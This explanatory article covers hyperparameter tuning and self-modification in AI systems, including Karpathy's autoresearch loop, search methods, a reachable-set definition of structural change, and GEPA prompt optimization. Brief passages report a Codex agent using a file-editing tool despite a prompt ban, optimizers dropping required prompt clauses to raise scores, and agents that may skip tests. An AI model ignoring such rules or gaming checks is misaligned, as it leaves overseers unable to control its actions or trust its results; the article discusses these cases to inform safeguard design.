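# Hyperparameter Tuning and Code-Level Self-Modification in AI Systems

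## The parts of an AI system that can be changed

Hyperparameter tuning and code-level self-modification are two ways for software to improve an AI system without a person designing every improvement. Tuning leaves the program's code unchanged and adjusts numbers such as the training algorithm's step size, the number of layers in a neural network, or the number of attempts an agent gets. Self-modification rewrites the code, including, in more ambitious designs, the code that searches for improvements. Engineers tune AI systems every day, but programs that usefully rewrite themselves are rarer and were impractical for a long time. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that before language models could write code, a self-modifying system had to search through vast spaces of assembly-like instructions or raw network weights.

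### One small agent, layer by layer

Suppose a small coding agent fixes bugs. A user gives it a bug report, and a program of a few hundred lines puts the report into a prompt and sends the prompt to a language model. The model returns a command, such as opening a file or running the tests. The program executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message that the bug is fixed or the program reaches a limit of, say, fifty steps.

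The language model itself consists of weights, which are billions of numbers learned during training. For each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction error, then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error. Training a large model this way is slow and expensive, so many experiments use a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, and change only the parts of the system around it.

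The fifty-step limit is a scalar hyperparameter, a single number that a program uses but does not learn. The agent has others, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. The training run that produced the model also had hyperparameters. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. Training does not correct a bad learning rate. If an engineer sets it ten times too high, the run goes badly, and someone has to notice and start again.

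Another part that can be changed is the prompt, a few paragraphs that describe the model's job and may include a reminder to run the tests before finishing. A prompt is hard to classify as either a setting or a program, because the code passes it along as text and the model treats it as instructions.

The few hundred lines of ordinary code make up the scaffold, also called the harness, which supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and control flow. An engineer could give the scaffold a tool for searching the whole codebase, or have it make three attempts at every bug and submit whichever passes the most tests. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights, but they describe the gains from changing the weights as more stable.

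The training code produces the weights. It consists of the definition of the network's architecture, the optimizer (the algorithm that uses errors to adjust the weights) and the loop that feeds in data. Editing this code does not change the agent until someone trains a new model, which is one reason experiments on training code mostly use very small models.

The last part is the search procedure, the code that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. For the bug-fixing agent, this could be a short script that makes one change, runs the changed agent on a hundred old bugs, and keeps the change if the agent fixes more of them than before. The script has its own numbers, such as how many bugs to test on, and if a language model proposes the changes, it also has a prompt and a scaffold. Everything that can be changed in the agent can therefore be changed in the search procedure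 too, though most systems leave it as their designers wrote it.

Changes to these layers can look alike in a text editor. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of an agent that edits training code, reproduces two edits from one run. At iteration 14, the agent raised a setting of the optimizer AdamW from 0.95 to 0.97, which makes the optimizer average the size of past gradients over a longer stretch. At iteration 27, it replaced LayerNorm, a component that subtracts the average from the signals inside the network and then rescales them, with RMSNorm, which only rescales them. Both edits change a line or two of the same file. People call the second edit structural, roughly because no value of the AdamW setting turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

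### Tuning the numbers

Hyperparameter optimization is an automated search through a predefined space of settings for the combination that gives the lowest error. No formula gives the error for a particular combination, so the only way to find it is to train a model with those settings and measure the result. Each trial therefore takes minutes or days of computing.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) built a typical space in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They took the training script of a small language model and had a parser collect every variable at the top level of the script with a name in capitals and a plain value. That gave fourteen settings, and the researchers chose a range for each by hand. Five of them show the variety:

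| Setting | What it controls | Range | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPTH | number of layers, and with it the overall size | 4 to 24 | 8 |
| TOTAL_BATCH_SIZE | tokens of text per update of the weights | 65,536 to 2,097,152 | 524,288 |
| MATRIX_LR | learning rate for the main weight matrices | 0.005 to 0.2 | 0.04 |
| WARMDOWN_RATIO | share of the run over which learning rates fall | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
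| WINDOW_PATTERN | which layers see only nearby text | six patterns | SSSL |

Some choices in this space make the model too big for the graphics processor's memory, and the run crashes. Ferreira and colleagues recorded each crash as an error of 100, about a hundred times worse than any real result, so that a method able to learn from its trials would avoid those choices. Methods differ in what they carry over from one trial to the next.

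Random search draws each setting at random from its range, runs the trial, and keeps only a record of the best result so far. Earlier trials don't influence later ones, so trial 200 is as likely to crash as trial 1, and more than half of the random trials in this space crashed. Researchers use random search as a baseline because it is easy to implement, its trials can all run at the same time, and any more sophisticated method should beat it.

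The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, keeps the settings and score of every past trial. Before each new trial, it ranks the past ones and splits them into a small group of good results and a larger group of the rest. It then builds a probability density for each group, ℓ(x) for the good trials and g(x) for the rest, using a Parzen estimator, which places a small bump on every observed value and adds the bumps up. TPE draws a batch of candidates from ℓ and runs the one with the largest ℓ(x)/g(x), which favors values that are common among good trials and uncommon among bad ones. If the good trials cluster around a learning rate of 0.04 and the bad ones are spread over the whole range, the next trial will probably use a rate near 0.04. The first few trials have to be random because there are no results to split yet. In its original form, TPE also treats each setting separately, so it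 can miss cases where two settings are good only in combination.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a summary of past trials rather than the trials themselves. The summary consists mainly of a mean m, the current best guess at all the settings together, a step size σ, and a covariance matrix C with an entry for every pair of settings. New trials come from a bell-shaped distribution around the mean, x ~ N(m, σ²C). The method draws a batch of trials, ranks them by score, moves m towards the better ones, and stretches C along the directions of the successful steps. The step size σ grows when m keeps moving the same way from batch to batch and shrinks when the moves cancel out. Because C links pairs of settings, CMA-ES can represent relationships that the original TPE cannot, such as a deeper network needing a smaller training batch to fit in memory.

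None of these methods can add a fifteenth setting to the list they search. The two AdamW numbers, for example, are missing from that list. *Autoresearch*, an online guide to the same training script, lists them at the top of the file with the other settings, but they are written as a pair, which is probably why the parser skipped them. The change from 0.95 to 0.97 is purely a matter of tuning, yet neither TPE nor CMA-ES could have made it unless someone had first added the setting to the list.

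### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

That training script comes from *autoresearch*, a project that several experiments on this subject use. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published the repository in March 2026. In it, a language model agent edits training code overnight without supervision. Karpathy (2026) writes that only three files matter. `prepare.py` downloads the data and measures results, and nobody changes it. `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English, and the human edits it.

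The loop runs as follows.

1. The agent reads the instructions, the current `train.py` and the results so far. The very first run uses the script untouched, to get a baseline.
2. It picks an idea and edits `train.py`. The idea may be a new learning rate or a new architecture.
3. It saves the edited version with git, a tool that records snapshots of code, so that there is something to go back to.
4. It runs the script. Training stops after five minutes by the clock, not counting start-up.
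5. It reads the resulting val_bpb, the measure of error, and writes it in a log.
6. If val_bpb fell, the edited version stays and the next experiment starts from it. If not, the agent restores the previous snapshot.

The agent then starts again, about twelve times an hour or a hundred times a night. In a version of *autoresearch* that another developer adapted for Apple computers, the agent has instructions to fix a typo and rerun after a crash, but to give up on an idea that is fundamentally broken, and to kill any run that passes ten minutes. When deciding whether to keep a change, it also has to weigh the improvement against the complexity of the code. An improvement of 0.001 probably does not justify twenty lines of ugly code, but the same improvement from deleting code is always worth keeping.

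The name val_bpb stands for validation bits per byte. The script shows the trained model text that it did not train on and adds up how badly the model predicted each token, the word fragments in which it reads. The sum comes out in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The guide to the code gives the formula:

val_bpb = (total error in nats) / (ln 2 × number of bytes of text)

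Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. If the errors on 1,000 bytes of text add up to 693 nats, val_bpb is 1.0, and the model could in principle compress that text to an eighth of its size, since a byte is eight bits. A lower val_bpb is better. Averaging per byte matters because an agent might change the vocabulary. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions over the same text, so per-token averages would not be comparable between models with different vocabularies.

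Differences in val_bpb are small. *AutoScientists* (2026) gave this task to a team of agents. The unmodified script scored 0.99476 and the best version scored 0.97769, a decrease of less than two percent.

The five-minute limit makes any two experiments on one machine comparable, however different the edits. A change that slows down each training step must also improve learning enough to make up for the lost steps, so the loop favours whatever learns fastest in five minutes on that hardware. Scores from different machines are not comparable, a drawback Karpathy accepts. When *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) moved the task from an H100, a data-centre processor, to a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory, its scores could not be compared with those from the H100.

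The agent may not edit `prepare.py`, so it cannot improve its score by changing the test. The task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explicitly prohibit changes to the time budget, the amount of test text, the data loader and the scoring function. Other groups have kept the same loop but changed the setup around it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), for instance, has the agent write out its reasoning after each experiment and controls how much of the validation data it may see.

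*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated design of machine learning systems, which large companies had used for years. It notes that AutoML systems tend to choose their next change by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas this agent can read papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that older architecture search was useless by comparison, because here a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. The method is new in what can appear in step 2, but its keep-or-revert rule is old. That rule is hill climbing, which follows a single path and almost never accepts a worse result in order to reach a better one later.

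### Editing another program, or oneself

Kahn points out that the agent in autoresearch adjusts the training code of a different and much smaller model and does not change its own set-up, so autoresearch is not quite a self-improving system. The agent is a commercial product such as Claude or Codex. The model that `train.py` produces has around 50 million parameters and takes no part in the research. After a hundred experiments, the small model predicts text better, but the only change for the agent is that it has a longer log to read.

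A self-edit, by contrast, is a change that a system makes to code it will later run. The bug-fixing agent could make one if its user gave it its own scaffold as the next project. If it adds the tool for searching a codebase and restarts, it will have that tool for every later bug and for the next round of work on its scaffold, so one improvement can help it make others. A bad edit can also affect later work. A mistake in the scaffold may disable the agent that would have repaired it, whereas a mistake in `train.py` wastes five minutes.

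Many designs split the work between a task agent, which solves the problems, and a meta agent, which modifies the system. If the meta agent can edit only the task agent, its own methods stay fixed, much as they do in autoresearch. If it can also edit its own code, the search procedure itself can change. An autoresearch agent would be editing part of its own search procedure if it had permission to rewrite `program.md`, which contains its instructions. Karpathy remarks that one could obviously keep revising this file to find the instructions that give the fastest progress, but the design leaves that job to the human.

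The boundary between learning and self-improvement depends partly on definition. In their survey, Ren and colleagues classify Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as only a learning system, because feedback changed how it played but not its learning algorithm. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, went further by storing its own problem-solving rules as code that it could alter and test, although much of its success depended on a user who discarded the unproductive rules. By that standard, a self-improving system has to rewrite its own logic. The survey's formal definition is broader, however, and includes any update that a system brings about in its own weights, prompts, memory or tools.

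Whether the gains continue matters more than the label. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as turning gains in a system into a stronger capacity to produce further gains, so repeated optimization alone does not establish it. After another thousand trials, TPE will still be choosing values for the same fourteen settings by the same rule. The autoresearch agent can write code that nobody listed beforehand, but it has the same abilities in its thousandth experiment as in its first. An agent that edits its own scaffold might do better, or it might run out of useful edits after a week.

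## What makes a modification structural

Researchers can disagree about which modifications are structural, even when they work with nearly the same training script. Ferreira and colleagues count the number of layers and the attention pattern as hyperparameters. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) adapted the *autoresearch* script to molecules and proteins, and compared an agent that could change anything in it with one that could only tune hyperparameters. Wijaya counts both features as architecture, so the tuning agent's instructions forbade new layers and new attention patterns. A comparison of tuning and structural search therefore means little unless it specifies which changes count as structural.

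There are four plausible ways to distinguish structural modification from hyperparameter tuning. The first is by the size of the edit. The second is by whether the edit is in code or in a settings file. The third is by whether it changes the algorithm itself or a number that the algorithm takes as given. The fourth is by whether the edited program does something that the old program could not do under any setting.

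### Size and location

The size of a code change is the easiest criterion to measure, but the least useful for judging whether the change is structural. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) point this out in *AI4AI-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents rewrite the training code of research projects. One changed line can replace a learning rule, while a thousand-line refactor can leave training unchanged. For example, most training scripts compute the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, in a line or two. If a programmer swaps squared error for absolute error on that line, outliers have less influence on the model. Splitting the script into ten files and renaming every variable is a much larger edit, but it produces the same model.

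A modification can edit source code without being structural, even though engineers usually keep code and settings in separate files. All fourteen of the hyperparameters that Ferreira and colleagues tuned are constants in `train.py`. An agent that changes `MATRIX_LR` from 0.04 to 0.05 edits source code, but it makes the same change as TPE does when it tries the value 0.05. Moving the constants to a separate file would not affect training.

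The test also fails in the other direction. NVIDIA's *LLM Pre-Training with NeMo Automodel* describes a training package that reads its settings from a text file. One entry, `_target_`, names the Python object that builds the model, and that object can come from a library or from a file on the user's disk. Changing this entry can give the run an entirely different network without changing NVIDIA's code.

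*Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) describes a system that rewrites its own search procedure. The system writes new search mechanisms in Python because code is explicit and easy to check before use, but Qu and Lu similarly argue that the same mechanisms could take the form of workflows, scripts or memory formats.

### Numbers that the algorithm takes as given

Chi and colleagues classify an edit by what it changes. They define a hyperparameter as a number that the training algorithm takes as given, whereas an algorithmic change rewrites the algorithm, for instance the loss or the rule for updating the weights. This distinction works well on clear cases. The simplest update rule is w ← w − ηg, where w is a weight, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises) and η is the learning rate. Changing the value of η keeps this rule, but replacing g with its sign creates a new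 one, in which every weight moves by the same amount regardless of the gradient's size.

Some numerical settings determine what the algorithm is. Suppose the loss is L₁ + λL₂, where L₂ is a penalty. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 looks like tuning, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 introduces a penalty that previously had no effect on training. Chi and colleagues count any reweighting of a loss term as a change to how the model learns. They count a change in an adapter's rank, which limits how complex an adjustment a small set of added weights can learn, as a change to how the run goes. Both decisions are defensible, but I doubt that anyone could derive them from the definition alone. In the benchmark, a language model had to judge each edit.

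### The reachable set

The remaining criterion compares what programs do. Let P be a program and S the set of all settings it accepts. Write P(s) for the behaviour of the program under the setting s, meaning its output for every possible input. The reachable set is then

R(P, S) = {P(s) : s ∈ S}

An edit that turns a program P into P′ is structural, relative to S, if the behaviour of P′ lies outside R(P, S). If that behaviour lies inside R(P, S), some setting of P would have had the same effect, so the edit was tuning, whatever form it took. Because R(P, S) is a set of behaviours, a refactor that preserves every output is not structural, however much code it changes.

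Fitting a line to three points shows how this works. The program computes y = ax + b, its settings are a and b, and the points are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The total squared error is

E = (−a + b − 1)² + b² + (a + b − 1)² = 2a² + 2(b − 1)² + b²

The error is smallest at a = 0, since any other a only adds to it, and b = 2/3, where it comes to 2/9 + 4/9 = 2/3. A better optimizer cannot reduce it further. No straight line can have heights 1, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1, because its height at x = 0 is always the average of its heights at −1 and 1.

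Replacing x with x² in the program lets it produce the curve y = x², with a = 1 and b = 0. This curve passes through all three points, so the error falls to 0. The edit is structural because the old program's reachable set contains only straight lines.

But suppose the programmer had written y = axᵏ + b from the start, with k as a third setting that could be 1 or 2. Going from the line to the parabola would then mean changing k from 1 to 2, which is tuning. The data, curves and errors are the same in both versions, which differ only in what the programmer chose to make adjustable.

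Whether a change is structural depends on which parameters the programmer lists, since adding a parameter can turn a structural change into tuning. Anyone who calls a change structural should therefore say which list they mean, and the list has to be fixed before the search starts. Once it is fixed, the limits of the search are a mathematical fact. If the list contains only a and b, no values of a and b produce the parabola, and a search over them will never get below 2/3.

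Three details need settling before the definition is usable.

1. **Ranges.** Ferreira and colleagues searched `MATRIX_LR` between 0.005 and 0.2. If S meant those ranges, a learning rate of 0.3 would be a structural modification, which is absurd. S should contain every value that the program accepts without an edit, even if a particular search covers only part of it.

2. **Dormant parameters.** A programmer could change y = ax + b to y = ax + b + cx² with c = 0. The outputs stay the same, so this edit is not structural. Setting c to 1 afterwards is only tuning of the new program. Yet together the two steps lead from a line to a parabola. The remedy is to compare the final program with the reachable set at the start of the run, not with that of the program one step earlier.

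3. **Which program.** Suppose someone fits the line by absolute instead of squared error. The best line moves from y = 2/3 to y = 1. Both are straight lines, so if the program is the fitted curve, with a and b as its settings, nothing structural has happened. If the program is the fitting procedure, which takes in points and returns a line, the change is structural, because the old procedure had no setting that made it return y = 1 for these points.

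Machine learning has the same two levels. A neural network is a program whose settings are its weights, and a training script is a program whose settings are its hyperparameters. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work mostly at the level of the network. They focus on the family of all functions that become available to an agent as it modifies itself, which is broader than R(P, S) because it includes the results of future edits. In their example, which also uses polynomials, switching to another optimizer changes how the learner searches among polynomials of a given degree, while raising the degree changes the set of polynomials being searched.

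Wang and colleagues prove that a learner keeps a general guarantee of performing well on new data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the reachable family has bounded capacity. Capacity here is roughly the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. By this standard, tuning a learning rate is harmless, but tuning depth or width changes the family. The list of fourteen hyperparameters from `train.py` contains settings of both kinds, so tuning a hyperparameter in the script, such as depth, can also be a structural change to the network.

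### Depth, heads and activation functions

Changing network depth is tuning relative to the script but structural relative to the trained network. `DEPTH` is a constant in `train.py`, and the script builds however many layers it specifies, but no choice of weights gives an eight-layer network a ninth layer. Qu and Lu fixed the depth at 8 in their experiments to stop the agent from changing the size of the architecture, but allowed changes to the attention pattern. Wijaya allowed changes to neither, and Ferreira and colleagues allowed changes to both. Because the three studies permitted different modifications, a result from one doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

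A published paper changed whether setting the number of key-value heads counts as a structural modification or as hyperparameter tuning. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Each attention head computes a query for the current token, compares it with a key for every earlier token, and mixes the corresponding values according to how well the keys match. In the standard design, multi-head attention, each of H query heads has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the query heads share one set, which makes text generation much faster but the model somewhat less accurate.

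Multi-head and multi-query attention were separate designs until Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, divided the H query heads into G groups, each with its own keys and values. Setting G = H gives multi-head attention, and G = 1 gives multi-query attention. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) gives the storage per layer as 2TGd numbers, where T is the number of stored tokens and d is the width of a head. A large model with an intermediate value, G = 8, averaged 47.1 on a set of summarization, translation and question-answering tasks and took 0.28 seconds per sample, compared with 47.2 and 1.51 seconds for multi-head attention.

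If a script has G as a setting, moving between the two old designs is tuning. Changing G in a finished model takes more work. Ainslie and colleagues had to average the key and value matrices within each group and then train the model for another 5 percent of its original training steps. *Grouped Value Attention* also describes multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed summary from which the model can recover keys and values. No value of G produces this design, so a script whose only relevant setting is G would need a structural modification to use it. Wijaya's agent often cut the number of key-value heads from five to one in its English-text models. Wijaya reports this as an architectural innovation, although it only changes the value of one number.

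The definition doesn't require settings to be numbers, so the choice of activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to its internal signals, can also be a setting. One of Wijaya's baselines picked architectures at random, choosing the activation function from a list of four: ReLU, GELU, SiLU and squared ReLU. Switching from squared ReLU to GELU is tuning relative to that list, but it would have been structural for the agent instructed to leave activation functions alone. The unrestricted agent also found gated layers, in which one set of signals multiplies another. The random baseline could never have tried these because they were not on its list.

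### Whole algorithms as settings

A menu can also list complete learning algorithms. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, call the resulting task CASH, for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization. Given algorithms A⁽¹⁾ to A⁽ᵏ⁾ with settings Λ⁽¹⁾ to Λ⁽ᵏ⁾, the aim is to find the algorithm and the settings that together give the lowest average error on held-out data. They turn this into ordinary hyperparameter optimization over one large space:

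Λ = Λ⁽¹⁾ ∪ … ∪ Λ⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ {λᵣ}

The new setting λᵣ selects the algorithm. All the other settings are conditional, meaning they matter only when another setting has a particular value. For example, the number of trees in a random forest is irrelevant if λᵣ selects a support vector machine. Network depth can work the same way, since settings for a third layer have no effect in a two-layer network.

Auto-WEKA's search space covered 39 classification algorithms from an existing software package. Ten of these wrap another algorithm, and two combine up to five others. TPE can search such a space because it updates its densities only for the settings active in each trial.

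The two remaining criteria classify CASH differently. Replacing a decision tree with a support vector machine changes the learning algorithm itself, so it can hardly count as adjusting a number that the algorithm takes as given. Yet it is tuning relative to Λ, and I think that is the right classification, because the search can only choose among algorithms that someone has already written. If nobody has implemented random forests, no value of λᵣ will produce one. *Auto-Model* (2019) criticizes the approach for this limitation, since users must first implement a large number of algorithms to get good results, which is very laborious.

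DARTS, a method for designing neural networks, goes further and makes the choice continuous. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, search for a small building block in which each connection between two points could perform any of eight operations, when the task is image recognition. Four are kinds of convolution and two are kinds of pooling. The other two are "identity", which passes the signal on unchanged, and "zero", which means no connection. Instead of choosing one operation o, the search network runs all eight on the input x and adds up the results with weights p:

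output = Σ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

The sum in the denominator runs over all eight operations, so the weights add up to 1. The α values are ordinary numbers that gradient descent can adjust. The algorithm alternates between changing α to lower the error on validation data and changing the network's weights to lower the error on training data. This shortened a search to a few days on one graphics processor, compared with 2,000 processor-days for an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues remark that the architecture could count as "a special type of hyperparameter", though one with many more dimensions than a learning rate.

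So the search in DARTS is tuning, even though its purpose is to design an architecture. An exponential is never zero, so no finite values of α switch an operation off completely, and the search can approach but not reach a network with a single operation per connection. The algorithm gets there with a final step, which *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) describes as keeping the most important operations and pruning the rest. This pruning is structural relative to the α values, but it is still a selection from the fixed list of eight operations, and neither step can add a ninth.

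### Schedules and settings that contain programs

Adding a learning-rate schedule to a script that uses one constant rate η is a structural modification of the training procedure, because no value of η makes the rate fall over time. The addition doesn't change the set of functions that the network can compute. Most people would still call a schedule a matter of tuning, and Wijaya's tuning agent was free to change it.

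`train.py` already has a learning-rate schedule, with settings for the warm-up, the final decline and the rate at the end. Setting the final rate equal to the full rate would keep the rate constant. The ranges that Ferreira and colleagues chose exclude this case, because they make the rate fall over at least the last tenth of the run, to at most a fifth of its full value.

Other learning-rate schedules cannot be produced by changing the settings. Wijaya's version of the script lowers the rate in a straight line, so a curved decline would require editing the code. A rule that halves the rate whenever the validation error stops improving is a bigger change, because the rates then depend on how training goes. Even a script that accepted a separate learning rate for every step could not reproduce that rule on all datasets, since someone would have to set the rates before training.

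The hardest case is a setting that the program runs as code. NVIDIA's `_target_` entry accepts any Python object that returns a suitable model. If S includes every file that anyone could write, the reachable set contains every model that Python can express, and no change of model is structural. In the extreme case, a program takes Python source as its only setting and executes it, so any change in what it does counts as tuning. The definition still holds in these cases, but it no longer distinguishes structural modification from tuning.

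The sensible fix is to count the code that a setting points to as part of the program. The `_target_` entry then works like λᵣ in CASH. Switching between existing model files is tuning, and writing a new file is structural. This fits the purpose of the distinction, which is to separate searching among options people have already provided from writing something new. The fix works less well for text that a language model interprets, such as a prompt, because there is no clear boundary between choosing a text and writing one.

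### Which uses of the word survive

Two uses of "structural" should go. It should not mean "large", and it should not mean "made in the source code".

Wijaya uses "structural" for changes to the network's architecture. This use is still helpful for identifying where a change happened, but an architectural change may or may not be tuning, depending on the list. The line that Chi and colleagues draw is also still useful, but for a different question, which is whether an agent altered the way a model learns. That question is best asked directly, and some borderline cases can be expected to need a judge.

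Qu and Lu's use of "structural" fits the reachable set best. Their system has an outer loop that adjusts an existing search procedure, for instance by freezing settings that have repeatedly failed to help. This loop cannot change how the procedure generates proposals or which results it accepts, and Qu and Lu call only changes of that kind structural. A further loop makes them by writing new Python code. In one run it added a form of tabu search, which no setting of the original procedure would have produced. Tabu search keeps a record of recent moves and avoids repeating them.

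The system was rewriting its search procedure, which only changed values in `train.py`, with the depth locked. It was therefore making structural modifications to the search procedure while only tuning the training script. Anyone who calls a modification structural thus has to specify a program as well as a list of parameters. For example, *Beneath the Diff* reproduces a swap of LayerNorm for RMSNorm that is structural relative to a script that can build only LayerNorm, but would be tuning in any script that offered both as options.

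## Prompts as settings and as programs

Although a prompt directs a model much as a program directs a computer, researchers who optimize prompts usually count them as settings. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system as a set of modules plus control flow, the ordinary code that decides which module runs when. Each module is a call to a language model and has a prompt and weights. *GEPA* treats the prompts and weights as parameters to be learned and keeps the control flow fixed. *Maestro* (2025) similarly separates an agent's configuration, which includes its prompts, from its graph, which defines which modules exist and how information flows between them. Ren and colleagues instead list prompts among the scaffold's structural components, together with memory, tools and control logic.

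Treating prompts as settings is convenient. Any string is a valid prompt, so a new one cannot introduce a syntax error. Prompts can also be tuned the way learning rates are, by changing them, scoring the result and keeping the better version. But methods designed for numbers don't carry over, because there is no way to average two prompts or increase one by five percent.

Breaking prompts into parts can make them more like ordinary settings. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt as a series of blocks, such as the role, the examples and the output format, each with a finite set of variants. Six blocks with five variants each, in a fixed order, give 5⁶ = 15,625 prompts. Choosing a prompt from that list is tuning in the same sense as choosing an activation function from a menu. In practice, however, a language model writes the variants during the search, so nobody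 has the list in advance.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimizer that several later studies use as a baseline. The systems it improved include one that answers questions requiring two searches. This system searches using the original question and summarizes the results, and then a module writes a second query. The module's original prompt was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

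1. It divides the training examples into a feedback set, for learning, and a Pareto set, for comparing candidates. It scores the original system on the Pareto set and makes it the first candidate in a pool.
2. It picks a candidate from the pool and one module to work on, taking the modules in turn.
3. It runs the candidate on a few feedback examples. It records what the module received and wrote, the score, and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler error.
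4. A language model reads the module's prompt together with these records, works out which instructions led to the failures, and writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA runs the changed system on the same few examples. If the average score rises, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole Pareto set. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the Pareto set.

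In step 2, GEPA picks randomly among the candidates that lead on at least one Pareto example, in proportion to how many examples each leads on. Suppose candidate A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 on three examples, and B scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. B has the better average, 0.6 against 0.5, so hill climbing would work only on B. GEPA picks A a third of the time, because A does something right on the first example that B does not. On four benchmarks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best candidate.

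GEPA replaced the one-line prompt for the second search with about a page of advice. According to the new prompt, the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, and the second query should not rephrase the question. In one of its examples, the summary contains the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, keeping the control flow the same throughout. The small open model Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 with the original prompts and 54.9 with GEPA's. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, reached 48.9. It used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark (a rollout is one scored run on one example), while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO was still better at competition mathematics, with 38 percent against 32. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised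 the average from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts evolved for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, so much of the advice in them must concern the tasks rather than the quirks of one model.

The instruction that GEPA gives the model in step 4 never changes. Promptbreeder, an earlier system that Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, evolved its equivalent of that instruction too. Each member of its population combined task prompts with a mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting those prompts. The program compared two members on a batch of problems and overwrote the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Sometimes a language model also rewrote the mutation prompt, following another instruction that stayed fixed. Promptbreeder thus changed part of its own search procedure without editing any code, but the rules for comparing and scoring members stayed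 as its designers wrote them.

### What the scaffold still decides

The bug-fixing agent can use only the tools that the scaffold provides, and it stops at step fifty, no matter how good its prompt is. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists many other things outside the prompt, including memory policies, permissions, verification and the points where a human must approve an action.

These limits are looser if the agent has a command line. A prompt can then tell the agent to keep notes in a file, which serves as memory, or to write a script for searching the codebase. But no prompt can raise the scaffold's fifty-step limit or grant a permission that the scaffold withholds.

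The difference between an instruction and code is clearest for checks. If the prompt includes the instruction "Run the tests before answering", the model will usually comply, but it may skip the tests, run only a few of them, or finish despite a failure. A few lines of code in the scaffold can instead run the tests whenever the model reports that a bug is fixed, so the model cannot skip them. If the tests pass, the scaffold submits the fix. If they fail, it adds the failures to the conversation and calls the model again.

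*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) measured how well a current agent obeys such an instruction. The experiment prohibited OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from using its file-editing tool, but only in the prompt. The logs contained 344 uses of the tool without the prohibition, and 7 and 4 under two versions of it, a reduction of 98 to 99 percent. That reduction is enough for a rule about coding style, but not for a rule against deleting customers' data.

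Optimization can also remove rules from a prompt. In a test by Acharya and colleagues, optimizers that could edit the whole prompt dropped required clauses to get higher scores. SPLICE prevents this by freezing the blocks that contain those clauses. But the researchers note that changing one block can still alter how the model acts on a frozen one.

Enforcing a rule in code also has a drawback, because the code applies the rule even where it does harm. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold that forces a coding agent to make one more check before it finishes. Success rose from 78.2 to 81.8 percent on 55 tasks of medium difficulty, but on 30 hard tasks it fell slightly, from 51.7 to 50.0 percent, and the agent took more turns.

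Rewording a prompt is sometimes a simpler fix than changing the code. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) studied a set-up in which a model writes a program and then reviews it in a second call. The first call alone solved 95.1 percent of 164 short programming problems. When the second prompt required a rewrite, the result dropped to 66.5 percent. Removing that requirement raised it to 96.3 percent. A gate in the code also prevented the drop, but it let only one problem through to the second call and blocked two useful corrections.

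### A prompt as an algorithm

Prompts can contain loops and conditions. "List the failing tests, fix the first one, rerun them all, and repeat until none fail" is an algorithm, and a model that follows it behaves as if the scaffold contained the loop.

A good prompt can replace a component of the scaffold. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level code for an AMD processor, with up to ten attempts per task, and measured how much of the chip's vector-processing capacity the code used. The average was 4.3 percent. Adding a component that retrieved passages from technical manuals raised it to 16.3 percent, while a single prompt from GEPA, without retrieval, reached 26.9 percent. The comparison favours GEPA because its feedback could include passages from the manuals, so the prompt could contain the same knowledge, and because GEPA optimized the prompt on the same tasks used in the comparison.

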